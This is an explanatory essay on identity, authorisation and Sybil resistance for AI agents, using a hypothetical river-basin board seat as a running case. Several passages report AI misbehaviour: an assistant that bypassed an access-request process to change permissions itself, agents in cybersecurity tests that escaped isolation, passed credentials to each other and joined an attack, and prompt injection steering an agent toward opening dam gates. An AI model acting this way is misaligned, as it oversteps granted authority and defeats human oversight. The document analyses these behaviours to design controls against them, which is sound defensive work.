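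An ordinary company acts through identifiable people, such as directors and employees, whereas an A-corp would act through a digital certificate. The owner would give a private key to a managing AI system, and whatever the manager signed with it would legally count as the A-corp's act. The manager could issue narrower permissions to other systems. In one of the article's examples, one instance may inspect network settings, another may look into outside services without spending money, and a third may buy things for up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the permission against a public register, without needing to know whether today's instance is the same as yesterday's.

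An A-corp could not defend itself by claiming that one of its subordinate systems had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise that system as a subordinate. The A-corp would pay damages from its own assets. Its owners could normally lose only what they had invested, but existing rules would let courts hold them personally liable if they had underfunded the A-corp, mixed its funds with their own or ordered the wrongdoing.

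The legal change needed is fairly small, because Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software rules can govern, although legislators wrote those laws with blockchain projects in mind. Arbel and colleagues want neither the blockchain nor the anonymity that usually comes with it. They also think the law should eventually require A-corps for AI agents that take public-facing actions. Voluntary use would miss some of the worst cases, because a pedestrian hit by an automated vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer has no wish to check anyone's credentials.

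### From scarce resources to coherent goals

The A-corp provides thin identity by design, through its registered owner. The claim that it also produces thick identity rests on a longer argument:

1. An agent with goals needs resources to achieve them. It needs computing power above all, because without it the agent cannot run.
2. AI systems would hold their resources through A-corps, so whichever system has the main key controls the means to its goals.
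3. The law attributes every signed act to the A-corp and takes compensation from its property.
4. A keyholder that shares full control with a system pursuing other goals may therefore lose everything. It will grant wide powers only to systems whose goals it is confident match its own, and narrow, temporary powers to the rest.
5. Some keyholders will misjudge this. Rival systems will then drain their A-corps, which will be unable to buy computing power and will cease to operate.
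6. The A-corps that remain will each act like a single agent with stable goals, and the threat of losing property will influence what they do.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with a hypothetical in which one instance of a model is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another instance of the same model is told to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance holds the key and cannot tell whether the other would accept any flight or fight for its own destination. It can start by letting the Copenhagen instance research taxi prices, then give it more power as trust grows, much as human founders do with new employees.

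This argument is attractive because no official needs to know what any AI system's goals are. But its first step assumes that those goals last. An agent whose goal is to finish one paper gains nothing from its A-corp's wealth next year, so it might reasonably spend all of it now. The second step assumes that the A-corp is the agent's only practical way to get computing power. An agent that could use a stolen account or a careless customer's machine would escape the constraint, which is partly why Arbel and colleagues favour compulsory registration.

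An A-corp's human owner is a further complication, because the profits ultimately belong to that person, who could take them out and close the A-corp down. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a sensible owner would pay the AI managers a salary by letting them spend part of the assets on their own goals. This would give the managers more reason to protect the assets, but the owner would be funding goals that nobody chose and that perhaps nobody understands.

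Selection is the weakest part of the argument when the A-corp holds a public seat. In a market, many companies compete and the badly run ones fail. Only one A-corp can hold the ninth seat on the river-basin board, and the contractor's fee arrives every month whether the forecasts are good or bad, so poor internal control may never bankrupt anyone. Relying on failure would also be harmful, since an A-corp that released the reservoir in error could lose all its money without putting any water back. Arbel and colleagues list catastrophic one-off harms among the objections they intend to answer, but none of their three replies addresses them directly.

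Arbel and colleagues first answer the charge that they treat software as if it had feelings. They say their argument depends only on how AI agents behave. Bacteria change direction when the mix of nutrients and toxins around them changes, and an AI agent can likewise avoid a fine without fearing it. This answers the charge as stated, but it leaves open whether legal penalties reliably influence AI agents. On that question, Arbel and colleagues direct sceptics to an interactive simulation they built. This demonstration falls well short of evidence from agents with real assets.

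A second objection is that a system might behave well only until it had enough power to stop behaving well. The reply is that making the system an A-corp would put its wealth where courts could see and seize it, give it something to lose by rebelling, and surround it with other A-corps that profit from legal order. These are advantages over agents that gather resources in secret. But an agent planning to rebel later would also keep its accounts in order, and courts could not tell from its visible assets what it planned to do with them.

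The third reply addresses the fear that successful A-corps would gradually take economic power from people. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits of automation will go to someone in any case, and that governments can tax A-corps, redistribute the money and keep AI out of critical sectors. They assume that humans will keep the vote and control the legislature. An institution that gave A-corps voting seats would weaken the protection this reply depends on.

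### The case for leaving duties with people

Jack Balkin's view makes most of this machinery unnecessary. Arbel and colleagues quote him in one version of their article as calling the division of rights and duties among people the "key question for law". In another version they present it as the *only* key question, but "only" is their word and not part of the quotation, so Balkin may have left more room for other questions than his critics suggest.

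People who share his view can answer the Walmart argument with strict liability, under which someone pays for harm even if they took every reasonable care. Arbel and colleagues say that punishing a person who could not have prevented the harm deters nothing and may be unfair. This overlooks the choices made before the harm occurs. The water authority may be unable to foresee a particular bad forecast, but strict liability still affects whether it uses the agent at all, how much power it gives the agent and how much insurance it buys. Strict liability works less well against an anonymous user on another continent, which is the kind of case where the A-corp has most to offer.

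*Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) separates the question of who pays for harm from the question of who counts as a legal person. A legislature can settle who pays through strict liability, or by making one party liable for another's acts, without giving the AI system any legal status. Even this human-centred approach depends on thin identity, because it needs a defendant whom the victim can find and a traceable cause. These may be missing when many companies' systems act together.

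Legal personality has never required a mind. Roman law treated towns and religious bodies as persons for practical purposes, and later systems did the same for guilds and companies. In 2017 New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal standing. Baeyaert agrees with Arbel and colleagues on this history but draws a different lesson from it. Arbel and colleagues take it to show that the law can invent a person whenever one is useful. Baeyaert stresses that human beings still direct companies and speak for rivers, whereas a legal person run by AI systems might have nobody inside it who could answer for its conduct. Developers could then blame the artificial person and take less care over its design.

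Legislators have so far been cautious about giving AI systems legal personality. The European Parliament raised the idea of liability for "electronic persons" in 2017, but the European Union then chose to regulate AI according to risk. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, so the Union has neither legal personality for AI nor special liability rules. Baeyaert finds that the United States and China have also avoided giving AI systems legal personality. *Beyond Personhood* favours limited recognition in particular settings, with final liability always on people.

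For the ninth seat, the human-centred view is the better starting point. The water authority is easy to find, can pay damages and chose to appoint the agent, so the gaps that justify an A-corp hardly arise. An A-corp also would not make the agent eligible where the law reserves a seat for natural persons. The board can still borrow the proposal's useful parts: a registered participant, a disclosed owner and a rule that nobody may escape responsibility by blaming a subordinate system.

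### What the board should write into its rules

The board's rules should name two things, because no single candidate does both jobs. The participant is the agent with its memory, whose papers the members read and whose record they judge. The responsible party is the water authority, which the courts can reach. For an advisory seat, the rules could read as follows:

1. The participant in the ninth seat is the agent in the secretary's register. Its entry lists the model version, the standing instructions, the memory file, the tools and permissions, and the contractor that runs it. The seat does not belong to the model, or to any name, face or manner of speaking.
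2. The water authority answers for everything the agent does in the seat, including what nobody foresaw. It names an official who attends meetings and takes questions. Its contract with the operator decides who bears the cost between them.
3. The contractor may use several instances to prepare a paper, but the registered agent has one voice. The contractor must declare any other agent it runs for a client with an interest in the river, and say whether the two share a memory or instructions.
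4. Promises belong to the seat, and the secretary records them in the minutes. If the agent loses its memory, the authority still owes the board the fish counts in April.
5. The contractor must report every change to the register entry. A change in what the instructions tell the agent to pursue, or a new model, suspends the appointment until the board confirms it.
6. The agent's own statements about whether it is the same participant carry no weight.

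The fifth rule will cause arguments, because a small edit to the instructions can have a large effect. The contractor should send the old and new wording together, and the board, not the contractor, should decide whether the aim has changed. If the board later lets the agent set water releases, it should add a seventh rule requiring the authority to hold insurance or a reserve large enough to pay for the damage if a town floods.

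## Issuing an identity and proving authority

The board's rules tie the ninth seat to one entry in the secretary's register. Human members can read that entry, but the computer that operates the dam's gates needs something it can check in under a second whenever a command arrives in the seat's name.

That computer has to make three checks, which people often confuse. **Authentication** establishes who sent the command. **Authorisation** establishes whether the sender may take this particular action. **Delegation** establishes on whose behalf the sender is acting, and whether that person or body held the power they passed on.

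A command can carry a valid signature and still be unauthorized. Suppose the board lets the agent change the release by up to 5% a day, and the agent signs an order to shut the gates completely. The signature is valid, but the order exceeds the permission. If the contractor then signs a wider permission that covers the order, the order is still unauthorized, because the contractor never had the authority over the gates to grant it.

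Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was tomorrow. Although nobody had attacked it, the assistant skipped the request within seconds and tried to change the permissions directly. If its developers had lent it an administrator's account to save time, the change could have gone through, and the log would have shown only the administrator.

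### From registration to revocation

The secretary first registers the agent under a number that no other agent has had or will have. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that every agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Many people skip this and give the agent their own password. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that the log may then show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or the agent opened it.

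The register also has to name the responsible principal, and the principal has to agree to be listed. Otherwise, the contractor could list any public body it liked. The water authority therefore signs the entry with its own key and names the official who will answer questions.

The agent then needs a key pair. The public key goes into the register, and somebody has to protect the private key. NIST reports that people often leave credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. It is safer to keep the private key inside a device that signs messages but never releases the key. A hidden instruction in a landowner's objection then can't make the agent reveal the key, because the agent never sees it, but could still make the agent request a signature on a document that shouldn't be signed. In a comment to NIST, the digital-identity company SpruceID (2026) recommended that agents rely on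 cryptographic modules validated under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such equipment.

Whoever controls the signing device can sign in the seat's name. If the device is kept in the contractor's office, a dishonest employee could sign a paper that the agent never wrote. The water authority could keep the device instead, but it would then have to run a signing service day and night.

Next, the authority lists what the agent may do, such as "Read gauges one to four, read the board's files and file papers with the secretary". Software can check each request against a list like this, but not against a vague instruction such as "Assist the board". NIST asked whether an agent's identity should last or belong to one task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. SpruceID suggests keeping the identity constant, so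 that auditors can follow it, and issuing permissions for a single task or session. A seat needs a lasting identity because the members judge its record over months, but its permissions can change at every meeting.

Each permission needs an expiry date. The ninth seat's permission could expire the day after each monthly meeting, so that a forgotten permission doesn't stay in force for years. A shorter-lived helper needs a shorter permission. NIST observes that organisations commonly run short-lived agents but don't all realise that the agents' credentials should be just as short-lived.

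The receiver then checks every act, not only the login at the start of the day. In Biometric Update's worked example, an employee called Emily asks an assistant for permission to view one dashboard. The software records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and the only permitted act, submitting one request. It accepts a matching request once. If the reply is lost and the agent sends the same request again, the software returns the original tracking number instead of filing a second request. The secretary's system could treat papers the same way, so that a dropped connection doesn't put two copies of the March paper on file.

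For important acts, the board may want a person's approval. That approval is worthless if the agent can press the approve button itself, so the person should confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a biometric check. NIST warns against asking too often. Attackers already flood people with login prompts until they approve one without looking, and a chair who gets forty requests a day from an agent would soon start approving them the same way.

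Finally, somebody must be able to cancel a credential before it expires. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a list of risks drawn up by the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity. The list includes credentials that outlast the agent, dormant credentials that an attacker could use, and "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change but its permissions don't. An expiry date eventually disables leftover credentials, but it does little about drift if the secretary renews the permission each month out of habit. The board's rules therefore suspend the appointment when the contractor installs a new model.

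### An identifier for each instance

The register identifies the agent, but a dispute over the March paper may depend on which running copy, or instance, wrote it. Chan and colleagues made an early proposal for labelling AI systems by instance. Their ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string that refers to one instance, and attributes, which are any facts that could help others decide how to deal with that instance.

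Attributes can cover an instance's behaviour, such as past incidents; its properties, such as safety test results; its context, meaning its standing instructions and stored memory; and its relationships to other instances. To show why relationships matter, Chan and colleagues describe a user who tells one instance to run an influence campaign. That instance creates many more, each aimed at one person. If each new instance's ID links back to the original's, an investigator who finds one instance can trace the rest.

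Older labels are more limited. An access key for a hotel-booking service identifies a user or a device, but can't identify the same AI system at another service. A user account separates one customer's activity from another's, but doesn't distinguish between instances of an AI system. A watermark shows that an AI system produced a text, but not which one.

Chan and colleagues explore an implementation in which deployers, the organisations that run AI systems for users, issue the IDs. A deployer is well placed to do this because it can see which instance is answering which customer. But somebody who downloads a model and runs it at home is their own deployer, and could attach any description they liked. The receiver always has to trust the author of the ID, since even a valid signature can't show that the contractor listed every incident.

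A record for a single instance may also contain very little. The copy that wrote the March paper existed for only one meeting. Chan and colleagues accept that incident histories would be more useful for long-lived future agents, and their design lets an ID carry information about a whole system or a particular user. For the ninth seat, the most relevant incidents are probably those involving the same model version at other public bodies.

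Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where AI systems move money or contact real people. A service could limit how fast an instance without an ID works, but they think it should still let that instance in. An instance with an ID might be allowed to skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

### What existing standards can do for an agent

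Much of the work since then has adapted standards that companies already use for logins and cloud software. Three of these standards would each help the ninth seat with a different part of the job.

**OAuth** lets a program use somebody's account without knowing the password. For example, when a person allows a calendar application to read their email, a server issues an access token, a short piece of data specifying what the application may do. The water authority's server could likewise give the ninth seat's agent a token for reading four gauges, and the gauge database would reject any other request.

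An ordinary token works for whoever presents it, like a cinema ticket. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a private key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. Two other extensions support delegation. Token Exchange lets an agent act for a person under its own name, and the record shows both. Rich Authorization Requests replace a broad permission such as "read files" with permission for one action on one named resource.

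**SPIFFE** (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives names to running programs. A server inside the company checks where a program is running and issues it a short-lived certificate, so nobody has to store a password for it. The contractor could use this to make sure that only the agent's software reaches the signing device. But only organisations that trust the contractor's server will accept the name, and identical copies of a program usually share it. The name also doesn't show what the water authority has approved.

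**Verifiable credentials** suit dealings between organisations. They are a standard form of the signed credentials described earlier, which the holder keeps and shows when needed. If the ninth seat's agent showed one from the water authority, the regional government could check it with the authority's public key, without calling the authority or having an account on its system. The check is useful only to the extent that the government has reason to trust the authority. A credential's signature also remains valid after the authority cancels it, so the government needs an up-to-date list of cancelled credentials.

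None of these standards proves which model produced an answer; that takes separate evidence from the hardware. They also don't help much when a member of the public sends an agent. NIST says organisations have little or no control over the identity of consumers' agents, and may struggle to tell an agent from a person when the person has shared their password. If a landowner's agent logs in as the landowner and files an objection, the secretary will record that the landowner filed it.

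### NIST's ten tenets

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's first ideas for a project in this area and asks for comments. NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts such a project. He also said that more people in the field want to adapt the existing standards than want to make a sharper break from them.

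On 27 October, NIST followed with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should intervene when the risks are higher. A tamper-evident log that the agent can't alter should record what it does.

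The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. This separation matters most against prompt injection, in which planted text changes what a language model attempts. A separate program with fixed rules determines whether each attempt goes through. If the landowner's objection leads the ninth seat's agent to try to open the gates, the program, which never reads the objection, will block the attempt. This arrangement does not prevent harmful acts that the rules allow, such as an agent with permission to file papers filing a misleading one.

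NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. Its August post describes some of the gaps. Work on tying agents to individual consumers' identities is at an early stage, and specialists have not agreed on the best way to deploy agents, including those that run on people's own computers. Engineers are still developing Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original permission along a chain of agents and help narrow it at each step. A board that made all ten tenets a condition of purchase would therefore have trouble finding a supplier that met them.

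The work is also unfinished. NIST plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with working examples. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still inviting comments. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

Advisory seats may also get less help from the project than delegated ones. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, the February paper excluded language models on their own and systems that only look up documents before they answer. An adviser of either kind would fall outside the project's plans, but a public body relying on its advice would still need to know who ran it.

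### Who should keep the register

The river-basin board could rely on a state register, a company's internal directory, or identifiers that no central body issues.

Estonia's government plans to give AI agents official "AI ID codes" to identify them and limit what they can do. In Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity*, the prime minister's office argues that people need to know whom an agent represents, what rights it has and who is ultimately responsible for it. The office hopes Estonia will be the first country to create official digital identities for AI agents.

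A public board would benefit from a state register because everyone in the country could check the same list, a court would probably accept it as evidence, and a small farm's agent would appear in it on the same terms as a power company's. However, the state knows little about what happens after registration. An official can confirm that the water authority registered an agent in January, but if the agent starts behaving strangely in June, only the contractor will know at once. If the state code also contained the agent's permissions, the board would have to go back to the state every time it wanted to change them. It would be simpler for the state to confirm who the agent is and for the board to decide what it may do.

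*AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that EU law still assumes that only people and organisations take part in digital life. EU electronic identity rules let people prove who they are, and the AI Act requires certain AI-generated content to be labelled, but neither lets an agent appear as an accountable participant. CEPS calls for cryptographic identities for agents, secure protocols for their dealings with people, and ways to certify the real-world context of an event.

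CEPS is right that a rule about agents' conduct is hard to enforce if nobody can tell which agent acted. But it does not say who would issue the identities, which would shape much of the system. CEPS also expects identities to help against coordinated manipulation. People who run such campaigns have no reason to register their agents, so the scheme would help only if websites and public bodies treated unregistered agents with more suspicion.

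In a company directory, the organisation that runs the agents also keeps the list. That organisation can react fastest because it controls the machines. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes tools that issue short-lived credentials, cap every agent's permissions, and withdraw extra powers automatically. When an agent acts for a user, the system can attach the user's details without giving the agent the user's password. For the ninth seat, however, the contractor would be vouching for itself. The board would learn only that the contractor's directory lists the agent, which would be weak evidence in a dispute with the contractor.

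Software can derive one kind of decentralised identifier from a public key without anyone's permission. The identifier works across borders and keeps working if any one company goes bankrupt. But nobody has vouched for it, and an operator can create a thousand of them in a moment. It becomes useful to the board only when the water authority signs a credential for it, and in doing so the authority acts as a register. If the contractor loses the private key, there may be no office that can restore the identifier.

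The best arrangement for the ninth seat combines parts of these options. The water authority should keep the official entry, because it is responsible for the seat. The contractor's directory can handle the programs that support the seat. If the region later adopts a state code, the secretary can add it to the entry for outsiders. A decentralised identifier would make sense if the board shared the river with another country and neither side accepted the other's register.

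### Privacy and the power to exclude

The ninth seat is a public role, so most of its entry can be public too. People who write to the board may need more privacy. For example, a tenant might use an AI assistant to object to a powerful neighbour's water licence. If the assistant's ID named the tenant and the neighbour could read it, the tenant might decide not to object.

Chan and colleagues suggest showing different attributes to different readers, so that a regulator might see the user's name while a website receives only confirmation that the instance has passed certain tests. The board could likewise accept proof that an objector lives in the basin without learning the address. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Chan and colleagues warn that anyone who receives a user's identity can pass it on, that a data breach could expose IDs to the public, and that a legal investigation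 could give a government access to them. Keeping only necessary data in the register, and deleting entries after a fixed period, would limit how much could be exposed.

Fast cancellation can also reduce privacy. If the gauge database checks with the issuer before each reading that the agent's credential is still valid, the issuer learns when the agent reads each gauge. This hardly matters for one public adviser, but if every resident's assistant were checked this way, the issuer would build up a detailed picture of who was dealing with whom. The database can avoid this by downloading a published list of all cancelled credentials and searching it privately, but the list is always slightly out of date.

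Whoever issues an identity can also refuse or suspend it. Suppose the regional government owns the dam and the ninth seat's agent reports that the dam is harming the wetlands. If the government also ran the register, it could suspend the agent "for technical review" just before the vote. The human members would lose their adviser without anyone formally dismissing it. A company that issues identities can likewise suspend a customer's agent, perhaps over an unpaid bill.

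This is a good reason to follow Chan and colleagues and let unidentified instances keep some access, at least for low-stakes uses. A resident should be able to send the board an objection even if the software that helped write it has no code, but nobody should be able to open a dam gate using software without one. For the seat itself, the rules should list the grounds for refusing or suspending an identity, require written reasons and allow a quick appeal to someone other than the issuer. Emergency suspensions can take effect at once, but they should lapse after a few days unless the board confirms them.

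### From the board to a sub-agent

Suppose the board lets the agent adjust the release between meetings. The agent uses a sub-agent, a smaller helper that watches one gate and corrects its flow. The agent should receive less power than the board has, and the sub-agent less than the agent.

| Holder | Permitted acts | Limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Set all releases from the reservoir | What the law allows | None, unless the law changes |
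| Ninth seat's agent | Change the release between meetings | 5% in a day and 15% in a month | Next monthly meeting |
| Sub-agent | Lower the flow at gate two | One command, up to 1% of the release | Ten minutes |

The secretary, acting for the board, signs a credential that contains the agent's public key and its limits. The agent signs a second credential for the sub-agent's key, with the narrower limits, and attaches its own. When the sub-agent sends a command, the gate's computer receives the command and both credentials. It needs to know only the board's public key in advance, and it works through the chain like this:

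1. It uses the board's public key to check the agent's credential.
2. It uses the agent's public key, which it finds in that credential, to check the sub-agent's credential.
3. It uses the sub-agent's public key to check the signature on the command.
4. It confirms that each grant lies within the one above it, and that the command lies within the last.
5. It confirms that no credential in the chain has expired and that nobody has revoked one.
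6. It adds the change to the running totals for the day and the month, and refuses the command if either total would exceed its limit.

If the sub-agent asks to lower the flow by 3%, the command fails at step four, even though the agent could make that change itself. The sub-agent may be reading weather reports from outside websites, which makes it the easiest part of the chain to trick. With these limits, an instruction planted in one of those reports could reduce the release to the river by at most 1%. The agent should also state whether the sub-agent may appoint its own helpers, which it may not do in this example.

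Step six is easy to overlook. An agent with a 5% allowance could appoint twenty sub-agents and give each of them 1%. Each grant would be smaller than the agent's own, and each command would be valid on its own, but together they could change the release by 20%. The water allowance therefore has to be divided among the sub-agents, or the gate has to track the total change they make. Permission to read a document can safely go to all twenty, because reading doesn't use it up.

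Longer chains of delegation cause more problems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South) lists agents that delegate to other agents, and agents that act for several users at once, among the cases that need robust authorisation. A sub-agent working for both the board and the irrigators would need a separate chain for each. Otherwise it might use the board's permission to read a confidential file and the irrigators' permission to send the file to them.

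### How much a thief can do before revocation

A credential can leak at any link. Suppose a thief copies a token that is valid for 15 minutes and can use it for 40 acts a minute. If the systems that receive those acts never ask the issuer whether the token is still good, the thief can carry out

40 acts a minute × 15 minutes = 600 acts

before it expires. It makes no difference if the secretary notices after two minutes and revokes the token, because nobody is checking. A person at a keyboard would struggle to do much damage in a quarter of an hour. Software can send 600 letters telling irrigators that the board has cut their water.

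If the receivers do check for revocation, the thief can act until the token expires or the receivers learn that it has been revoked, whichever comes first. If the secretary takes six minutes to notice the theft and the updated list takes four more to arrive, the thief has ten minutes, enough for 400 acts. Checking with the issuer before every act would remove the four-minute delay, but the thief would still have the six minutes before the secretary notices, enough for 240 acts.

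Shortening the token's life helps even when nobody notices. A token that lasts one minute allows 40 acts, but the agent has to fetch a new one 1,440 times a day, and the seat stops working whenever the issuing server goes down. This precaution would be excessive for filing a monthly paper, but it may be worth it for moving the gates if they hold their last approved position while the server is down.

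Tying the token to a private key stops a thief who has copied only the token, but not an intruder who has taken over the agent and can use its key to sign requests. The intruder would also keep receiving new tokens, so their short expiry would no longer help. The secretary would have to revoke the agent's credential, and the gate would have to reject every sub-agent credential that depended on it.

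The figure of 40 acts a minute also applies only to a single thief. During OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, agents that should have been isolated found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and passed access information to one another. Biometric Update cites an investigation by the research organisation METR, which found that around 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack that followed. If 700 agents each used the board's stolen token at 40 acts a minute, they could carry out 420,000 acts in 15 minutes. The receiver should therefore limit the total rate of acts for each token, however many programs present it, and treat a sudden jump in that rate as a reason to suspend the token.

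Limiting the total effect can matter more than speed. With the running total in place, even 420,000 commands to the gates could not change the day's release by more than 5%. A running total cannot protect confidential submissions, because a thief needs to read them only once. The board should use its shortest-lived credentials for actions that nobody can undo, and let the duty engineer revoke those credentials at any hour without waiting for the chair.

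## Preventing one participant from counting as many

The gate's computer can check whether the same key signed two messages, but not whether two different keys belong to different participants. A laptop can generate a thousand key pairs in seconds. If the contractor did this and gave each key its own name, the secretary could receive a thousand validly signed papers, all from one agent.

In a **Sybil attack**, one actor poses as many separate participants to gain influence. This threatens anything the board opens to the public, such as a consultation, but the nine seats are at little risk because the secretary knows whom the board appointed. Language models have made the attack easier to hide, because one program can write hundreds of objections that don't share a sentence.

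### Douceur's result

*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, studied peer-to-peer networks, in which members' computers serve one another without a central server. These networks protect themselves through redundancy. For example, they may store a file on five computers so that one faulty machine can't destroy it. This protection fails if one machine is posing as all five.

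Douceur showed that a network cannot rule out one participant posing as many without a "logically centralized authority", unless its members have equal resources and coordinate with one another, assumptions he considers "extreme and unrealistic". Such an authority is a body that everyone trusts to decide who gets an identity, even if it has many local offices.

Members who know each other only through messages have few ways to test whether two identities are separate. They can set every identity a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer an hour, but this works only under two conditions, neither of which holds on the open internet. Everyone must have roughly the same computing power (resource parity), because somebody with fifty computers could pass as fifty members. Everyone must also take the test at the same time (coordination), because otherwise one computer could solve Monday's puzzle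 under one name and Tuesday's under another.

That leaves two options. A trusted issuer can check people and give each of them one identity, or the system can require money or another limited resource for each identity. The second option still allows extra identities but limits how many an attacker can get.

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check this by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive for a large system. The issuer also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities, as the secretary does with credentials.

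### What a false majority costs

Suppose the river-basin board runs an open consultation on the August release, and 400 people reply. All of them want to protect the wetlands. The operator of a large farm wants the opposite, and can create an extra identity for $2, which pays for an email address, a phone number and a little computing. With 401 identities the operator has a majority of the 801 replies, for

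401 × $2 = $802.

This is the most expensive case, and it is rare because real participants seldom all agree. If they split 220 to 180, the operator can win by adding 41 identities to the smaller side, which costs $82.

The board could charge a fee for each identity. If winning the consultation is worth $50,000 to the farm, the fee would have to be about $125 for 401 identities to cost more than the farm could gain. But the 400 honest participants would have to pay it too, spending $50,000 in total to raise the farm's cost to $50,125. Most of them would probably stay away, and the farm could then buy a majority for less.

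The board can avoid part of the problem by reading replies for their reasons and evidence instead of counting them, so that 401 versions of one argument carry no more weight than one. But a large number of submissions could still make the useful ones hard to find, and members would struggle to ignore a summary showing that most respondents opposed the cut.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows what can happen when nobody checks how many agents each person controls. It opened on 27 January 2026 and let agents post, comment and vote on each other's posts. Within days it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could access the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

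Anyone could have registered millions of agents with a short program, because the site did not limit the rate of registration. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI system, so people could post as agents. According to Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots".

An attacker didn't need to register, because Moltbook's database exposed every agent's secret access key and one outsider could have posted as any of them. Outsiders could also edit existing posts, and Wiz questions whether the votes and reputation scores from that period are reliable. Moltbook's team fixed the vulnerabilities within hours of the first report.

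The figure of 17,000 is a count of owner records, and the number of people behind them is unknown. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found 18,651 owner accounts on X, the social network Moltbook used to identify owners. Of these, 30.9% had no followers, which suggests that some people opened accounts just for Moltbook, although newcomers to X also start with no followers. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that linking an agent to a human was optional, so there could also be more people than recorded owners.

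Some of the names suggest mass registration. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 31% of the first 22,020 agents belonged to groups of three or more with the same basic name, including 167 versions of "coalition_node". A shared name is weaker evidence of mass registration when it is an obvious choice, such as "Gpt", which 125 agents used, because many people could have chosen it independently.

Most of the registered agents may never have taken part. Moltbook later claimed over 2.8 million on its homepage, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found only 175,036 that had posted or commented by 29 March, though its data collection may have missed some comments. The paper also couldn't determine whether any particular agent was acting on its own, was following a person's directions or was actually a person. If a public body had asked Moltbook's agents for their opinion, it would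 not have known how many participants had answered or what kind they were.

### Four remedies

A body can limit each participant to one voice in four main ways, and each of them keeps somebody out.

| Remedy | Whom it excludes | How somebody can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| One seat per principal | Agents with no declared principal, and informal groups that can't register | Split one business into several companies |
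| Proof of personhood | People who can't attend a check or refuse a body scan, and AI systems acting for themselves | Buy or rent other people's proofs |
| Deposits | People without spare money | Pay, and avoid detection |
| Invited membership | Newcomers, and critics of whoever sends the invitations | Invite allies, or secretly fund several members |

**One seat per principal** means counting the people or organisations that agents act for. An irrigators' association could run forty agents and still have one vote. A farmer could divide one farm among five companies and claim five seats, so the board would have to check who controls each company. It could require companies to disclose their owners and treat those under common control as one principal.

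*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) applies a similar rule to a whole electorate. Every citizen would get one AI agent, which would study each proposed law and vote according to that citizen's preferences. Lavi hopes this would make direct democracy practical, since few people have time to read every bill. The number of votes couldn't exceed the number of citizens. But if most citizens' agents ran on one company's model, a flaw in that model could change millions of votes without any false identities.

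**Proof of personhood** shows that a participant is a living human who hasn't already registered, ideally without revealing who they are. An issuer might compare a scan of each person's iris with earlier scans, or ask everyone to attend a meeting at the same hour, since nobody can attend in two places at once. The proof is good evidence on the day of the check, but the holder can sell it afterwards. If 401 residents each accepted $20 to hand over their proofs, the false majority would cost $8,020, ten times as much as before but still affordable for a large farm. The proof also can't show who wrote a submission, because a real person can register and then let an agent do everything else.

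**Deposits** look fairer than fees because honest participants get their money back, but undetected attackers do too. If the board held a $50 deposit from each participant for a month, an operator with 401 identities would tie up $20,050. At 5% annual interest, that would cost the operator about $84, far less than the $802 it would pay with a $2 fee per identity. Deposits only help if the board catches fake identities and keeps the deposits on them. If it caught one in ten, the operator would lose about $2,000 on average.

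**Invited membership** makes false identities hard to create, because the attacker has to fool people who know the members. It suits a board of nine but defeats the purpose of an open consultation. It also gives power to whoever chooses the members. A chair who wants more water for farms could invite six farming groups and one environmental group, all of them genuine and separate.

The river-basin board should fill its seats by invitation and limit each principal to one seat. In the consultation, it could confirm that each respondent lives in the basin before counting their reply. It could still read replies from people who prefer not to prove where they live, since they may have something useful to say about the fish.

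### Separate participants with the same judgement

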